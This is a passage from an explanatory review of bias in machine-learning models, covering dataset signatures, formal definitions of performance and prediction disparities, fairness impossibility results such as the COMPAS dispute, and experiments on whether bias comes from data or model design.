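These differences make programs perform worse on datasets they weren't trained on. Programs trained to find images containing cars had an average precision (a summary of how well they find the right images) of 53.4% when tested on the dataset they had trained on, but an average of only 27.5% on other datasets.

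Dataset bias doesn't require unfairness to anyone. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, warn readers not to confuse it with gender or race bias. They note that a dataset of indoor furniture is mostly free of social bias but represents the world extremely badly. They also repeated the game of guessing which dataset an image came from, using three large modern datasets. Their model was right for 84.7% of images, compared with 33.3% by chance.

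More recently, *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) disputed what such scores measure. Saleknia and Sabokrou noticed that the three datasets contain images of different sizes, and that resizing them leaves traces a model can detect. They made 1,000 meaningless textures, each 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, one of the three datasets. Three models trained to play the game assigned between 75% and 83% of these textures to DataComp. Saleknia and Sabokrou then used a program to group real images by content, without using their source datasets. The groups matched the datasets for only 46.95% of images.

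They conclude that the datasets' contents differ much less than the earlier scores implied. The textures are good evidence that image size inflates those scores, but the grouping test may understate the remaining differences. A simple classifier that used the same content features but, unlike the grouping test, learned from the datasets' names reached 66.91%. It may have used leftover traces of resizing, or the datasets may differ in ways too subtle to dominate the grouping.

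Text datasets are recognizable too. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) tested seven collections of conversations between people and chatbots. They hid the chatbots' replies and deleted telltale markers, such as placeholders for names. A classifier still identified the source 53.3% of the time, against 14.3% by chance. Suh and Chang then matched pairs of collections on topic, purpose, length and how users followed up, which lowered accuracy by only 3 to 6 percentage points. They call the identifying traits "signatures", as Torralba and Efros also did, and that word is much harder than "bias" to mistake for a claim about discrimination.

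Other researchers study recognizability and demographic imbalance together. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a program could almost perfectly identify which of four collections an X-ray came from, perhaps because of differences in scanners, processing or text printed on the images. It also reports disparities between demographic subgroups and a drop in performance on X-rays from other collections, and treats both as effects of "dataset bias".

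Two datasets can be hard to tell apart and still be unfair. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found that the English and multilingual parts of LAION-5B have very similar mixes of age, gender and race. Comparing only those mixes would show little difference, even though both parts are mostly male and mostly white. Two datasets that each have equal numbers of men and women could still be easy to tell apart by the size of their pictures.

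### Many names for one disparity

The reverse problem also occurs, when researchers give one disparity several names. Li and colleagues list three terms for a performance disparity:

- "minority group bias", from *Epistemic Uncertainty-Weighted Loss for Visual Bias Mitigation* (2022), by Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues
- "dataset bias", from Adeli and colleagues
- "bias as underrepresentation", from *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023), by Wang and Russakovsky

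The same three papers supply three names for a prediction disparity: "sensitive attribute bias", "task bias" and "bias as spurious correlation".

These terms are not exact synonyms, as Li and colleagues partly acknowledge when they say that some definitions describe a bias and others describe its causes. "Underrepresentation" describes the data. It often makes a model less accurate for the smaller group, but it may not if the task is easy or the groups are alike in the relevant ways. Adeli and colleagues use "task bias" for bias that arises because an attribute is linked to the outcome in reality, not just in the sample. For instance, HIV speeds up brain aging, so a model meant to detect HIV in brain scans may learn to detect age instead. Replacing all six terms with the names of two disparities would clarify what the models do but lose this information about why they do it.

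Papers keep introducing new names for kinds of bias. *From Global to Local* (2025) separates "bias as demographic disparity" from "bias as spurious correlations", and illustrates both with gender. It defines demographic disparity as a difference in performance between groups. But a reader who knows the fairness criterion called demographic parity, which concerns how often each group receives a certain output, could easily think the term means a difference in those rates.

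### How researchers decide who counts

Terms like "gender bias" and "racial bias" also don't specify how researchers assigned people to groups. LAION-5B has no demographic labels, so Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used two programs, FairFace and DeepFace, to guess each person's gender and race. The estimated share of male faces was 57% to 61% with FairFace and above 70% with DeepFace. Black women were underrepresented according to DeepFace but slightly overrepresented according to FairFace. The sampling error was at most about half a percentage point, so nearly all of this disagreement comes from the programs.

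The programs have performance disparities of their own. On its own benchmark, FairFace identifies race correctly for 93.7% of white faces and 75.4% of others. An estimate of racial bias in a dataset may therefore depend on a tool that is itself racially biased. (The finding that most faces are male is safer, because both programs agree on it.)

Human labels have limits too. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) describes a widely used set of gender labels for photos as "perceived" gender, meaning they record how people look to others. It also cites evidence that pictures of women tend to have warmer colors than pictures of men, and that the two contain different objects. A model that responds to those colors or objects could seem to be responding to gender.

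Studies often use "race" to mean something narrower. Adeli and colleagues describe their method as learning features "impartial to race", but they measured skin shade, in six categories. The language studies used names or dialect. Skin shade, names and dialect can all vary within a race and overlap between races, so a model could pass a test based on names and fail one based on skin shade or dialect.

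The choice of categories can also leave people out. Blodgett and colleagues cite research which found that software for working out whom a pronoun refers to assumes everyone is either male or female. A test of "gender bias" built on the same assumption would not measure how the software treats nonbinary people. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, found that researchers often equate race with ethnicity, and that studies of gender and occupation often rely on US employment data. A model that matches the US job market could still be wrong about who does which jobs in India.

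## Can a model be biased in one sense and unbiased in another?

Yes, a model can approve women and men equally often but make far more mistakes about women. A model that makes no mistakes can still approve men far more often. Li and colleagues treat unequal error rates and unequal approval rates as the two predominant kinds of bias in neural networks. They formally define each by what a model does, because researchers sometimes dispute the causes of bias.

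### The two definitions

A model has a performance disparity, which Li and colleagues call Type I Bias, if

sup |d(Ŷ, Y | A = a) − d(Ŷ, Y | A = a′)| > 0.

Ŷ is the model's prediction, Y is the true outcome, and a and a′ are two values of the attribute A, such as female and male. The function d is a measure of performance within one group, such as accuracy. "Sup" (supremum) means the largest gap across all pairs of groups and all measures in M, "the set of all potential performance metrics". So a model has Type I Bias if any measure of its performance differs between any two groups.

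It has a prediction disparity, or Type II Bias, if

sup |P(Ŷ | A = a) − P(Ŷ | A = a′)| > 0.

P(Ŷ | A = a) is the share of group a that gets a particular prediction.

Only the first formula contains Y, so an auditor can measure a prediction disparity without knowing who would repay. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) say that many legal and professional frameworks compare approval rates for this reason.

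Li and colleagues sort four familiar fairness criteria by the disparity that each rules out.

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | A violation is a |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | True positive rate and false positive rate | Performance disparity |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | Performance disparity |
| Accuracy parity | Share of people classified correctly | Performance disparity |
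| Demographic parity | Share of people given each prediction | Prediction disparity |

A model that meets one of the first three criteria can still have Type I Bias, because the definition covers every measure. The lender's model in the opening example was equally accurate for women and men, but its true positive rates differed.

### Two lenders

Suppose a lender receives applications from 100 people in each of two groups. Half of each group would repay, and the lender approves half of each group.

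| | Would repay: approved | Would repay: refused | Would default: approved | Would default: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Group B | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

The approval rate is 50% in both groups, so there is no prediction disparity. But the lender is right about everyone in group A and only 60% of group B, where it turns away 20 people who would repay and lends to 20 who won't.

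A second lender also has 100 applicants from each group, but 80 people in group A would repay and 20 in group B would. Its model approves exactly those people. In both groups, accuracy and the true positive rate are 100% and the false positive rate is zero, but approval rates differ by 60 percentage points.

These cases prove that each disparity can exist without the other, but they don't show how often that happens with real models, which are rarely perfect.

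### The synthetic experiments

Li and colleagues tried to produce the same two patterns by experiment. They created synthetic data in which each example had one useful number, U, and an attribute, A, equal to 1 or −1. They trained a very simple classifier on these data and averaged the results over ten trials.

| Intended result | Accuracy, A = 1 | Accuracy, A = −1 | Positive predictions, A = 1 | Positive predictions, A = −1 |
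|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance disparity only | 100% | 65.33% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Prediction disparity only | 85.98% | 85.97% | 35.9% | 64.6% |

In the first experiment, one group supplied only about 1% of the training data, and the best cutoff for U was meant to differ between the groups. The classifier learned the majority group's cutoff and applied it to everyone.

The printed formulas do not give the reported numbers. They make the correct answer positive whenever U is above zero, in both groups, so a classifier with its cutoff at zero would never be wrong. In the test data for A = 1, two-thirds of the values of U are near 1 and the rest are near −1. For A = −1, the formulas subtract 1 from U, which leaves two-thirds of the values near zero, with about half of those on each side. The classifier would therefore give positive predictions to 66.7% of the first group and 33.3% of the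 second. This would be a prediction disparity with no performance disparity, the reverse of what the experiment was meant to show. The formulas also make A = 1 the rare group in training, although according to the text it is A = −1.

The reported table would roughly fit a different design, in which one-third of the first group and two-thirds of the second were truly positive and the classifier missed half of the second group's positives, so a misprint seems likely. The conclusion still holds, because the example of the first lender shows that the pattern is possible, but nobody could reproduce the experiment from its description.

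In the second experiment, 99% of the training examples with A = 1 were negative and 99% of those with A = −1 were positive. The classifier learned to rely on A. When Li and colleagues tested it on data in which half of each group was positive, it was about 86% accurate for both groups, but the groups' rates of positive predictions differed by 28.7 percentage points.

Li and colleagues took the equal accuracy to mean that there was no Type I Bias. But other measures calculated from the same table differ between A = 1 and A = −1. For A = 1, the classifier found about 72% of the actual positives and made almost no false positive predictions. For A = −1, it found nearly all the actual positives but wrongly labeled about 29% of the negatives as positive. Under Li and colleagues' definition, this model has both kinds of bias.

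It could hardly have been otherwise. If p is a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate, then its rate of positive predictions is

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

If two groups have the same base rate p, the same TPR and the same FPR, they also have the same rate of positive predictions. So when base rates are equal, groups with different rates of positive predictions must also differ in TPR, FPR or both. An experiment on balanced test data therefore cannot produce Type II Bias alone unless "performance" means something narrower, such as accuracy.

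### Adult and CelebA

Li and colleagues next turned to Adult, a set of real census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year.

| | Higher income | Lower income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,769 | 14,423 | 16,192 |
| Men | 9,918 | 22,732 | 32,650 |

Li and colleagues' figures show about twice as many men as women in the dataset, but their caption and text both say it has more women. The error does not affect their experiments, because they built new training sets with chosen proportions for those.

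To study performance disparities, Li and colleagues began with equal numbers of higher-income women, lower-income women, higher-income men and lower-income men. They then reduced one sex's share of the training set, keeping that sex evenly split between higher and lower incomes. For example, a training set might include all the men but only 100 women, 50 from each income group. As the minority shrank, the model became less accurate for it, especially when very few examples were left, while accuracy for the majority stayed about the same. This happened whether women or men were the minority. Accuracy differed between the sexes even with balanced training, so Li and colleagues plotted how far each sex's accuracy moved from its balanced-training level. The plots therefore show the effect of imbalance, not the whole disparity.

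To study prediction disparities, they kept the numbers of women and men equal and varied the link between sex and income. In the two most extreme training sets, either every woman had a higher income and every man a lower one, or the reverse. They measured the link by the conditional entropy H(Y | A), the uncertainty about income that remains once a person's sex is known, which is zero when sex completely determines income. As H(Y | A) fell, the model's predictions for women and men differed more.

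The test set for this experiment had 7,076 records, divided equally among the four combinations of sex and income, so 1,769 were of higher-income women. That is the total number of such women in Adult. Unless the test set repeats records, any higher-income woman used in training was also in the test set. Such overlap makes the results a weaker guide to how the model would treat new people, but it is unlikely to explain a trend that ran in both directions.

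Li and colleagues got similar results with CelebA, the collection of face photos, when they trained a model to recognize blond hair. When the training set had few men, the model was less accurate for men, and the gap narrowed as they added more men. In a second set of tests, they tied hair color to sex. In the most extreme case, all 89,754 training images followed the pattern. They tested these models on 720 images in which both sexes were equally likely to be blond. As the link between hair color and sex in the training data weakened, accuracy improved and scores on measures designed for prediction disparities fell.

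Where the link was strongest, the average gap in accuracy between women and men was, surprisingly, close to zero. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may have been making arbitrary predictions for both sexes. The gap could also have been small because the model relied on sex to predict hair color. A model that called every woman blond and no man blond would be right about half of the women and half of the men in this test. Its accuracy would be the same for both sexes, but its true positive rate would be 100% for women and 0% for men, the largest gap possible.

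The experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that having too few examples of a group tends to produce a different pattern of bias than a link between group and outcome does. They don't support the paper's stronger conclusion that the two biases are "unrelated phenomena". Because the test sets on Adult and CelebA had equal base rates, any model with a prediction disparity there also had unequal true or false positive rates.

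### When a perfect model is biased

Base rates often differ between groups outside a balanced test set. In the full Adult dataset, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women are in the higher income category. A model that predicted every income correctly would therefore have Type II Bias, because its rate of higher income predictions would be 19.5 percentage points greater for men than for women.

Type II Bias is a violation of demographic parity, so Hardt and colleagues' objection to demographic parity applies here too. Lindloff and Siegert (2025) give a related reason for doubt in *Defining bias in AI-systems*, arguing that distinguishing between people becomes discrimination when it is based on characteristics irrelevant to the decision. On that view, a lender that correctly sorts applicants by whether they will repay is not discriminating, even if the groups fare differently.

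A 19.5-point gap may still matter. It could reflect unfair pay, and a government deciding whom to help might want to know about it. But to call the model biased, someone has to argue that women and men should get the same predictions despite their different incomes. Using the formula means choosing that standard, but doesn't justify it.

The definition works better for shortcuts that a model should not learn. Suppose that blond hair is correlated with being female in the training photos but not in the test photos. A perfect model would then show no prediction disparity, so a disparity would be a sign that the model had learned the misleading correlation. Li and colleagues describe this as the usual way to evaluate methods for countering Type II Bias. But under these conditions, the bias cannot occur without a difference in error rates.

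### When no imperfect model is unbiased

The definition of Type I Bias has the opposite problem because it covers so many measures that an imperfect model can hardly satisfy them all when base rates differ.

COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, made this conflict famous. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* quotes ProPublica's article as saying that the overall rate of mistakes was roughly the same for both races. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both.

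Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides were describing the same arithmetic. Northpointe's measure was the positive predictive value, or PPV: the share of people with a positive prediction for whom it turns out to be true. For COMPAS, a positive prediction is a high-risk rating. The measures are related by

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot also have the same true and false positive rates, unless the model produces no false positives or no true positives. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

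A lending model can be unbiased by two measures and biased by a third. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants in one group and 50 of 100 in another would repay. In both groups, the lender approves 90% of those who would repay, and 90% of the people it approves do repay. So it approves 72 good borrowers and 8 bad ones in the first group, and 45 good borrowers and 5 bad ones in the second. The false positive rate is 40% in the first group (8 of 20) and 10% in the second (5 of 50). The lender could equalize the false positive rates only by making one of the other two measures unequal.

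Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who will have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- People who will not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

All three conditions can hold at once only if base rates are equal or perfect prediction is possible. Allowing small gaps helps little, because a score can nearly meet the conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result also applies to scores that people assign without a computer.

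More recently, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, compared three broader requirements. The first is that scores have the same distribution in each group, the second is that they have the same distribution in each group among people with the same outcome, and the third is that people with a given score have the outcome equally often in each group. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can meet more than one of these. They also proved that, if a score can take infinitely many values, equal error rates at any finite number of cutoffs do not guarantee equal error rates at the rest, so no finite series of such checks could show that a score was free of Type I Bias.

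When base rates differ between two groups, a model that makes yes-or-no decisions can be equal on four of the measures Li and colleagues list only if it is right about everyone or wrong about everyone. The four are accuracy, true positive rate (TPR), false positive rate (FPR) and positive predictive value (PPV). A group's accuracy is p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR), where p is its base rate. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their accuracy can be equal only when TPR = 1 − FPR, and their PPV can be equal only when TPR or FPR is zero. Meeting both conditions requires either a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, or a TPR of 0 and an FPR of 1.

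A model that selects people at random can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds and still be more accurate for one group than another. Bargh and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a bank that selects mortgage applications for closer review. About 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers would repay on time. At one setting, the model selects 30% of the people in each group who would repay and 30% of those who would not. It meets both criteria, but its accuracy is about 57% for experienced workers and 66% for young workers. Bargh and colleagues show that, when base rates differ, only a random classifier can meet both criteria.

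In *Maximal Fairness*, Defrance and De Bie (2023) examined seven common fairness measures, six of which use the true outcomes. They found that when base rates differ and trivial solutions such as perfect prediction are excluded, a model can satisfy any two of the measures at once, but never more than three.

Under the full definition, a prediction disparity can occur alone only if base rates differ and the model is either right about everyone or wrong about everyone. A performance disparity can occur alone much more easily, as the first lender shows. If "Type I Bias" instead means a gap in one named measure, the two kinds of bias are easier to separate. Li and colleagues used the term this way in their synthetic experiments, with accuracy as the measure.

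### Using an attribute or being correlated with it

Li and colleagues also describe Type II Bias in words, saying that the model "depends on demographic attributes to make predictions". This suggests that the model uses a person's sex or race, but the formula requires only that its predictions correlate with sex or race. A model can meet either condition without meeting the other.

A model's predictions often correlate with a protected attribute that the model does not use. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, simulated an employer that had always hired based on work experience. Men in the simulation had an average of 11 years' experience and women had 5. A model that used only experience selected men at a higher rate. Similarly, the misprinted formulas in Li and colleagues' first experiment describe a classifier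 that does not use A but whose predictions differ by 33 points between the groups.

A lender can also use applicants' sex to make decisions that aren't correlated with sex. It could rank women and men separately by their chance of repaying and approve the top half of each list. It would need to know every applicant's sex, but its approval rate would be 50% for both. Lipton and colleagues showed that separate cutoffs like these are the most accurate way to equalize approval rates.

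Some developers try to equalize outcomes by using the protected attribute in training but not as an input to the finished model. When Lipton and colleagues tried this on their simulated employer, the model nearly equalized hiring by favoring long hair, which was more common among women and so served as a crude proxy for sex. It rejected some short-haired women whom the experience-only model would have hired, and helped some long-haired men.

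The distinction has legal consequences. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited 79,251 personal loans from a US online platform whose model excludes race and gender. The platform withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same information about borrowers. It overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Profits fit this pattern, with an annual return of 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men, and a lower return on loans to Black borrowers than to other racial groups. Adding race and gender to the model would correct these errors, reducing a performance disparity, but it would also break fair lending law.

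It is not always possible to tell from a model's results whether it uses an attribute. Hardt and colleagues showed this with two imaginary cases. In the first, a score combines a relevant fact, such as an applicant's financial activity, with the protected attribute or a close substitute, such as the language the applicant speaks at home. In the second, the score is the applicant's wealth, which directly affects repayment and is correlated with the attribute. Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that scores, outcomes and group membership had the same joint distribution in both cases. Every measure covered by Li and colleagues' two definitions would therefore have the same value in both cases, even though most people would probably judge the two scores differently.

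The two scores also need opposite corrections. To satisfy equalized odds, the first lender should remove the attribute from its score, while the second, which has never used the attribute, would have to add it.

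## How can a study show whether a bias came from the data or the model?

When "dataset bias" is used to name the origin of a bias, it means that the gap between groups would have been smaller with different data and everything else the same. "Algorithmic bias" in its narrow sense is the same kind of causal claim about the learning algorithm. A table of one model's errors can't support either claim, because it doesn't show what the errors would have been with different data or a different algorithm. To find that out, researchers usually have to change one of the two and compare the results.

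### The PULSE dispute

In June 2020, researchers argued publicly about whether training data explained a bias in PULSE, a Duke University program that turns a blurry picture of a face into a sharp one. PULSE had turned a pixelated photo of Barack Obama into the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that the system made everyone look white because its network was trained on photos of mostly white people. LeCun added that the same system would make everyone look African if it were trained on photos from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, then a leader of Google's team on AI ethics, objected that the harms of machine learning can't be reduced to biased datasets.

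The experiment LeCun described was sensible, and his prediction may well have been right, but the predicted result would not rule out the algorithm as a source of bias. Many sharp faces shrink to the same blurry picture, so PULSE has to pick one. If it makes everyone look white after training on mostly white faces, and everyone look African after training on mostly African ones, it replaces the minority with the majority in both cases. A different way of picking might avoid this with the same training data.

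Sara Hooker argues in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021) that model design also affects bias. One example is compression, in which engineers remove many of a network's connections so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Overall accuracy may barely change while errors rise on the kinds of examples that were rare in training. The dataset stays the same, so a change in the data can't have caused the extra errors.

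### Changing the data

A simple test is to balance the training data and see whether the gap between groups disappears. Li and colleagues balanced the Adult census records by sex and income and still found a gap. Over ten trials, the model's accuracy averaged 85.15% for women and 78.38% for men. Because the data was balanced, neither a shortage of one sex nor a link between sex and income in the training set can explain the difference.

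A bias that remains after the data are balanced may still come from the data, because equal numbers of examples may not contain equal amounts of information. Li and colleagues conjecture that some groups are inherently harder to classify. For example, women's incomes might be easier to predict from the census answers than men's. When they balanced the CelebA face photos, their model was again more accurate for women, and they suggest this is because blond hair is easier to see when it is long.

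Face recognition gives a similar result. Wang and Deng (2019), in *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, built two training sets for a model that decides whether two photos show the same person. The first has 2 million images in roughly the racial proportions of the world's population. The second has 1.3 million images, with 7,000 people in each of four categories labeled Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African. With an ordinary training objective, the model was more accurate for Caucasian than for African faces by 5.6 points after training on the first set and by 2.8 points after training on the balanced one.

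Balancing seems to have halved the gap, but the two sets also differ in size and in the people they include. Wang and Deng ran a better-controlled test by fixing the number of people at 12,000 and raising the Caucasian share from 40% to 70%. The gap grew from 5.5 to 7.7 points, so the racial mix does affect it.

Bias that remains after balancing could still come from the data. Wang and Deng took faces from an existing collection, but it had too few Asian and Indian people, so they downloaded more photos from the web. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) later found that Asian and Indian faces tend to fill more of the picture in this training set than in the test photos. Image quality may also matter, since the gap between Caucasian and African faces widened when Wang and Deng blurred the test photos or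 added noise.

Training on equal numbers of faces from each racial category may not be the best way to get equal accuracy. Gwilliam and colleagues drew 89 training sets from the balanced collection, each with 5,000 people and 18 photos per person, and varied the racial mix. Accuracy was more even with 30% African faces and 23.3% from each of the other three categories than with 25% from each, and overall accuracy was 75% both times. The most even results came from a set that was 25% African and 75% Asian. Picking the best of 89 sets probably exaggerates its advantage, because some will do well by chance. Even so, a gap that remains after balancing is a poor measure of how much bias the model added.

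Li and colleagues still list the root cause of performance disparities as a question for future research, because the disparities can survive balancing.

### Changing the training

The opposite experiment keeps the dataset fixed and varies the network or how it is trained. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) trained 29 architectures (arrangements of a network's layers and connections) on gender-balanced parts of two face datasets, CelebA and VGGFace2. Their 355 training runs used different training objectives and settings.

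The study measured bias by rank disparity. A photo's rank is the number of photos of other people that the model places closer to it than a second photo of the same person. A rank of zero means a correct match. If women's photos have an average rank of 5 and men's an average of 3, the rank disparity is 2.

Different architectures had different disparities on the same data, and accuracy was a poor predictor of which were fairest. Among models with error rates below 30%, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.113 on CelebA and 0.291 on VGGFace2.

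Dooley and colleagues conclude that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves". They also cite an earlier finding that face-recognition networks show similar biases before any training. That finding is good evidence that training data are not the only cause, but the test photos could also be a cause. If one group's photos are blurrier or more alike, many networks will have more trouble telling those people apart.

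The word "inherent" also fits poorly with some of Dooley and colleagues' own results. The best trade-offs between error and disparity came from five families of architecture on CelebA but only two on VGGFace2, and the best training objective varied by architecture. If the architecture alone determined the bias, the ranking of architectures should not depend on the dataset. Some architectures also gave very different results when the team trained them three times from different random starting points, a difference due more to chance than to data or design.

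Gwilliam and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion, calling data "clearly the determining factor" in both accuracy and fairness. They compared four face-recognition methods and found that the race of the people in the training set mattered much more than the method. But Gwilliam's and Dooley's teams each found a large effect from whatever they varied most. Gwilliam's four methods all used the same type of network, and none adjusted its training for race. Dooley's team tried many networks but only two datasets, both balanced by gender.

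A training objective that does take race into account can greatly reduce the gap between groups. Face-recognition systems often use a margin, an extra distance that training forces between photos of different people. Wang and Deng set larger margins for groups whose faces the model separated less well, and adjusted the margins during training. On the balanced data, this reduced the gap between Caucasian and African faces from 2.8 points to almost nothing.

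This is evidence that a change in training can remove the gap, but not that training caused it. For example, the lender whose clerks recorded women's late payments as defaults could offset the error by lowering its cutoff for women, but the records would still be the cause of the gap.

### Measuring the dataset and the model separately

Another approach is to score bias in the dataset and the model separately and see whether the two scores change together. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2022) did this for facial expression recognition in *Assessing Demographic Bias Transfer from Dataset to Model*. They kept the same network throughout and used AffectNet, a collection of faces labeled with expressions such as "happy" and "angry". AffectNet has almost equal numbers of men and women, but 72% of its angry faces are men's. Of all its faces, 64.4% are white.

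Their score for a model starts with recall, another name for the true positive rate, which they calculate for each expression. For expression y and n demographic groups, the disparity is

ID(y) = 1/(n − 1) × Σₛ (1 − R(y, s) / max R(y, s′)),

where R(y, s) is the recall for group s and the maximum is the recall for the group with the best result. If the model recognizes 60% of angry men and 45% of angry women, the disparity is 1 − 45/60 = 0.25. The overall score is the average across expressions.

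| Attribute balanced | Overall disparity, original mix | Overall disparity, balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.157 | 0.091 |
| Race | 0.284 | 0.297 |

Each row compares training sets of similar size, which matters because more data reduced the disparity even when the mix stayed the same. For race, the disparity fell from 0.422 with 2,839 images to 0.268 with 283,901.

Balancing the data by gender clearly helped, which suggests that the link between gender and expression in the data had been affecting the model. Balancing by race did not help. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues suggest that expressions may differ between racial groups, or that the photos of some groups may be of lower quality. Lower-quality photos would still be a problem with the dataset, so the result doesn't show that racial bias came from the model.

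The measure may be part of the reason. The test set has 4,000 images and eight expressions. If its racial mix resembles that of the training set, six of the seven racial groups have an average of only about 30 test images per expression. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% for every group. With so few images, chance differences between the racial groups would still produce a disparity of about 0.2, measured against the highest-scoring group. For two genders with about 250 images each per expression, chance would produce a disparity of only about 0.07. The score of 0.091 after gender balancing is therefore close to what such a model would get, while the race scores could not be expected to fall near zero.

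Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second dataset, FER+, where balancing by race also roughly doubled the statistical link between gender and expression. An experimenter who changes one feature of a dataset can easily change another unintentionally.

Hosseini and colleagues also scored datasets and models separately. Four facial-expression datasets had bias scores between 27.9% and 30.4%, and seven models scored between 14.6 and 19.0 out of 100. They say that reporting both scores lets readers distinguish bias from the dataset from bias from the model. But the dataset score averages seven measures and the model score averages four different ones, so the scores don't show that the datasets contributed twice as much bias as the models. They also merged the datasets to train the models, so readers can't check whether a dataset with a higher score produces a more biased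 model.

The study's comparison of architectures also has problems. The study fully trained four of the models but only fine-tuned the other three (briefly adjusted previously trained networks). The most and least biased models were both fully trained, but their learning rates differed by a factor of 100.

At least one of the dataset measures does not seem to match its formula. The measure is meant to capture how much knowing a person's group reduces uncertainty about the expression label. Hosseini and colleagues give percentages for all four datasets together, and applying the formula to those percentages yields between 5% and 6% for gender. The scores they report for the individual datasets are between 61% and 65%.

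### Bias amplification

In the earlier example of the shoppers, a model exaggerated a gender imbalance in its training photos. Zhao and colleagues introduced a measure of this amplification in *Men Also Like Shopping*. For an activity such as cooking, it works like this:

1. Count the training photos in which the cook is a woman and divide by all those in which the cook is a woman or a man. The result is 66%.
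2. Run the trained model on new photos with a similar mix of people and activities, and calculate the same share from its predictions. The result is 84%.
3. Subtract the first share from the second. The amplification is 18 percentage points.
4. Repeat for every activity, each time using the gender that was more common in training, and take the average.

The abstract of *Men Also Like Shopping* reports a disparity for cooking of 33% in training and 68% in predictions. Each figure is women's share minus men's (roughly 66 − 33 and 84 − 16).

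Amplification averaged 5 points across 212 activities, and 7.2 points across those in which one gender made up more than 70% of the training examples. Women were 60% of the people serving in the training photos and 88% in the predictions. But fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

Amplification can occur without a faulty algorithm, even though it looks like bias that the model adds. Suppose 66% of the cooks in a set of photos are women, and one photo is too dark to show the cook's gender. "Woman" is the best guess because it has a 66% chance of being right. If every photo were that dark, a model that always picked the most likely label would label every cook a woman. If there were equal numbers of female and male cooks, the model would have no majority to favor. The amplification in this example therefore depends on both the imbalance in the data and the rule of always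 picking the most likely label.

Zhao and colleagues adjusted the model's predictions to keep each gender ratio close to the one in the training data. This reduced average amplification for activities by 40.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Even removing all the amplification would only have returned the predictions for cooking to 66% women, as in the training data, because the method corrects the bias added during training but not the original imbalance.

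The 2017 measure also doesn't separate two kinds of error. The activity in a photo can skew a model's gender labels, and gender can skew whether the model recognizes the activity. Suppose 100 new photos show 66 women and 34 men cooking. One model recognizes the cooking in every photo but labels 18 of the men as women, so 84% of the cooks it identifies are women. Another labels everyone's gender correctly but recognizes the cooking in only 63 of the women's photos and 12 of the men's, which also gives 84% (63 of 75).

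*Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), by Wang and Russakovsky, separates these two directions. To measure the effect of gender on activity, it compares how often the model predicts cooking for women with how often women are actually cooking, and does the same for men. To measure the effect of activity on gender, it compares the predicted and actual genders of the people who are cooking. It also accounts for each gender's overall share of the dataset. If 65% of the people in a dataset are men, an activity in which 60% are men is less male than the dataset as a whole, although the 2017 measure would treat it as biased toward men. Li and colleagues' 2025 review lists the directional measure among those in use, along with a version that handles several attributes at once.

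### Does every gap have a single source?

These experiments try to separate the data's contribution from the model's, which may be impossible when the two interact. The table uses Wang and Deng's results to show this, listing the accuracy for Caucasian faces minus the accuracy for African faces, in percentage points.

| Training data | Ordinary objective | Adaptive margins |
|---|---|---|
| World-population mix | 5.64 | 0.48 |
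| Equal numbers per race | 2.76 | −0.15 |

Changing both the data and the objective reduces the gap by 5.79 points. The data's share of that reduction depends on which change comes first, and both ways of calculating it are correct. Changing the data first removes 2.88 points, or half of the total. Changing the objective first removes 5.16 points, which leaves only 0.63 for the data, or 11%.

The cautious lender described earlier, which refused women because it had few records of them, is a more extreme case. The disparity would disappear if the lender had as many records of women as of men, or if it stopped subtracting two standard errors from each group's repayment rate. All of the disparity could therefore be attributed to either the data or the model. A study that divides a disparity exactly between the two, as *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* does for COMPAS,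 has to rely on some convention for handling interactions.

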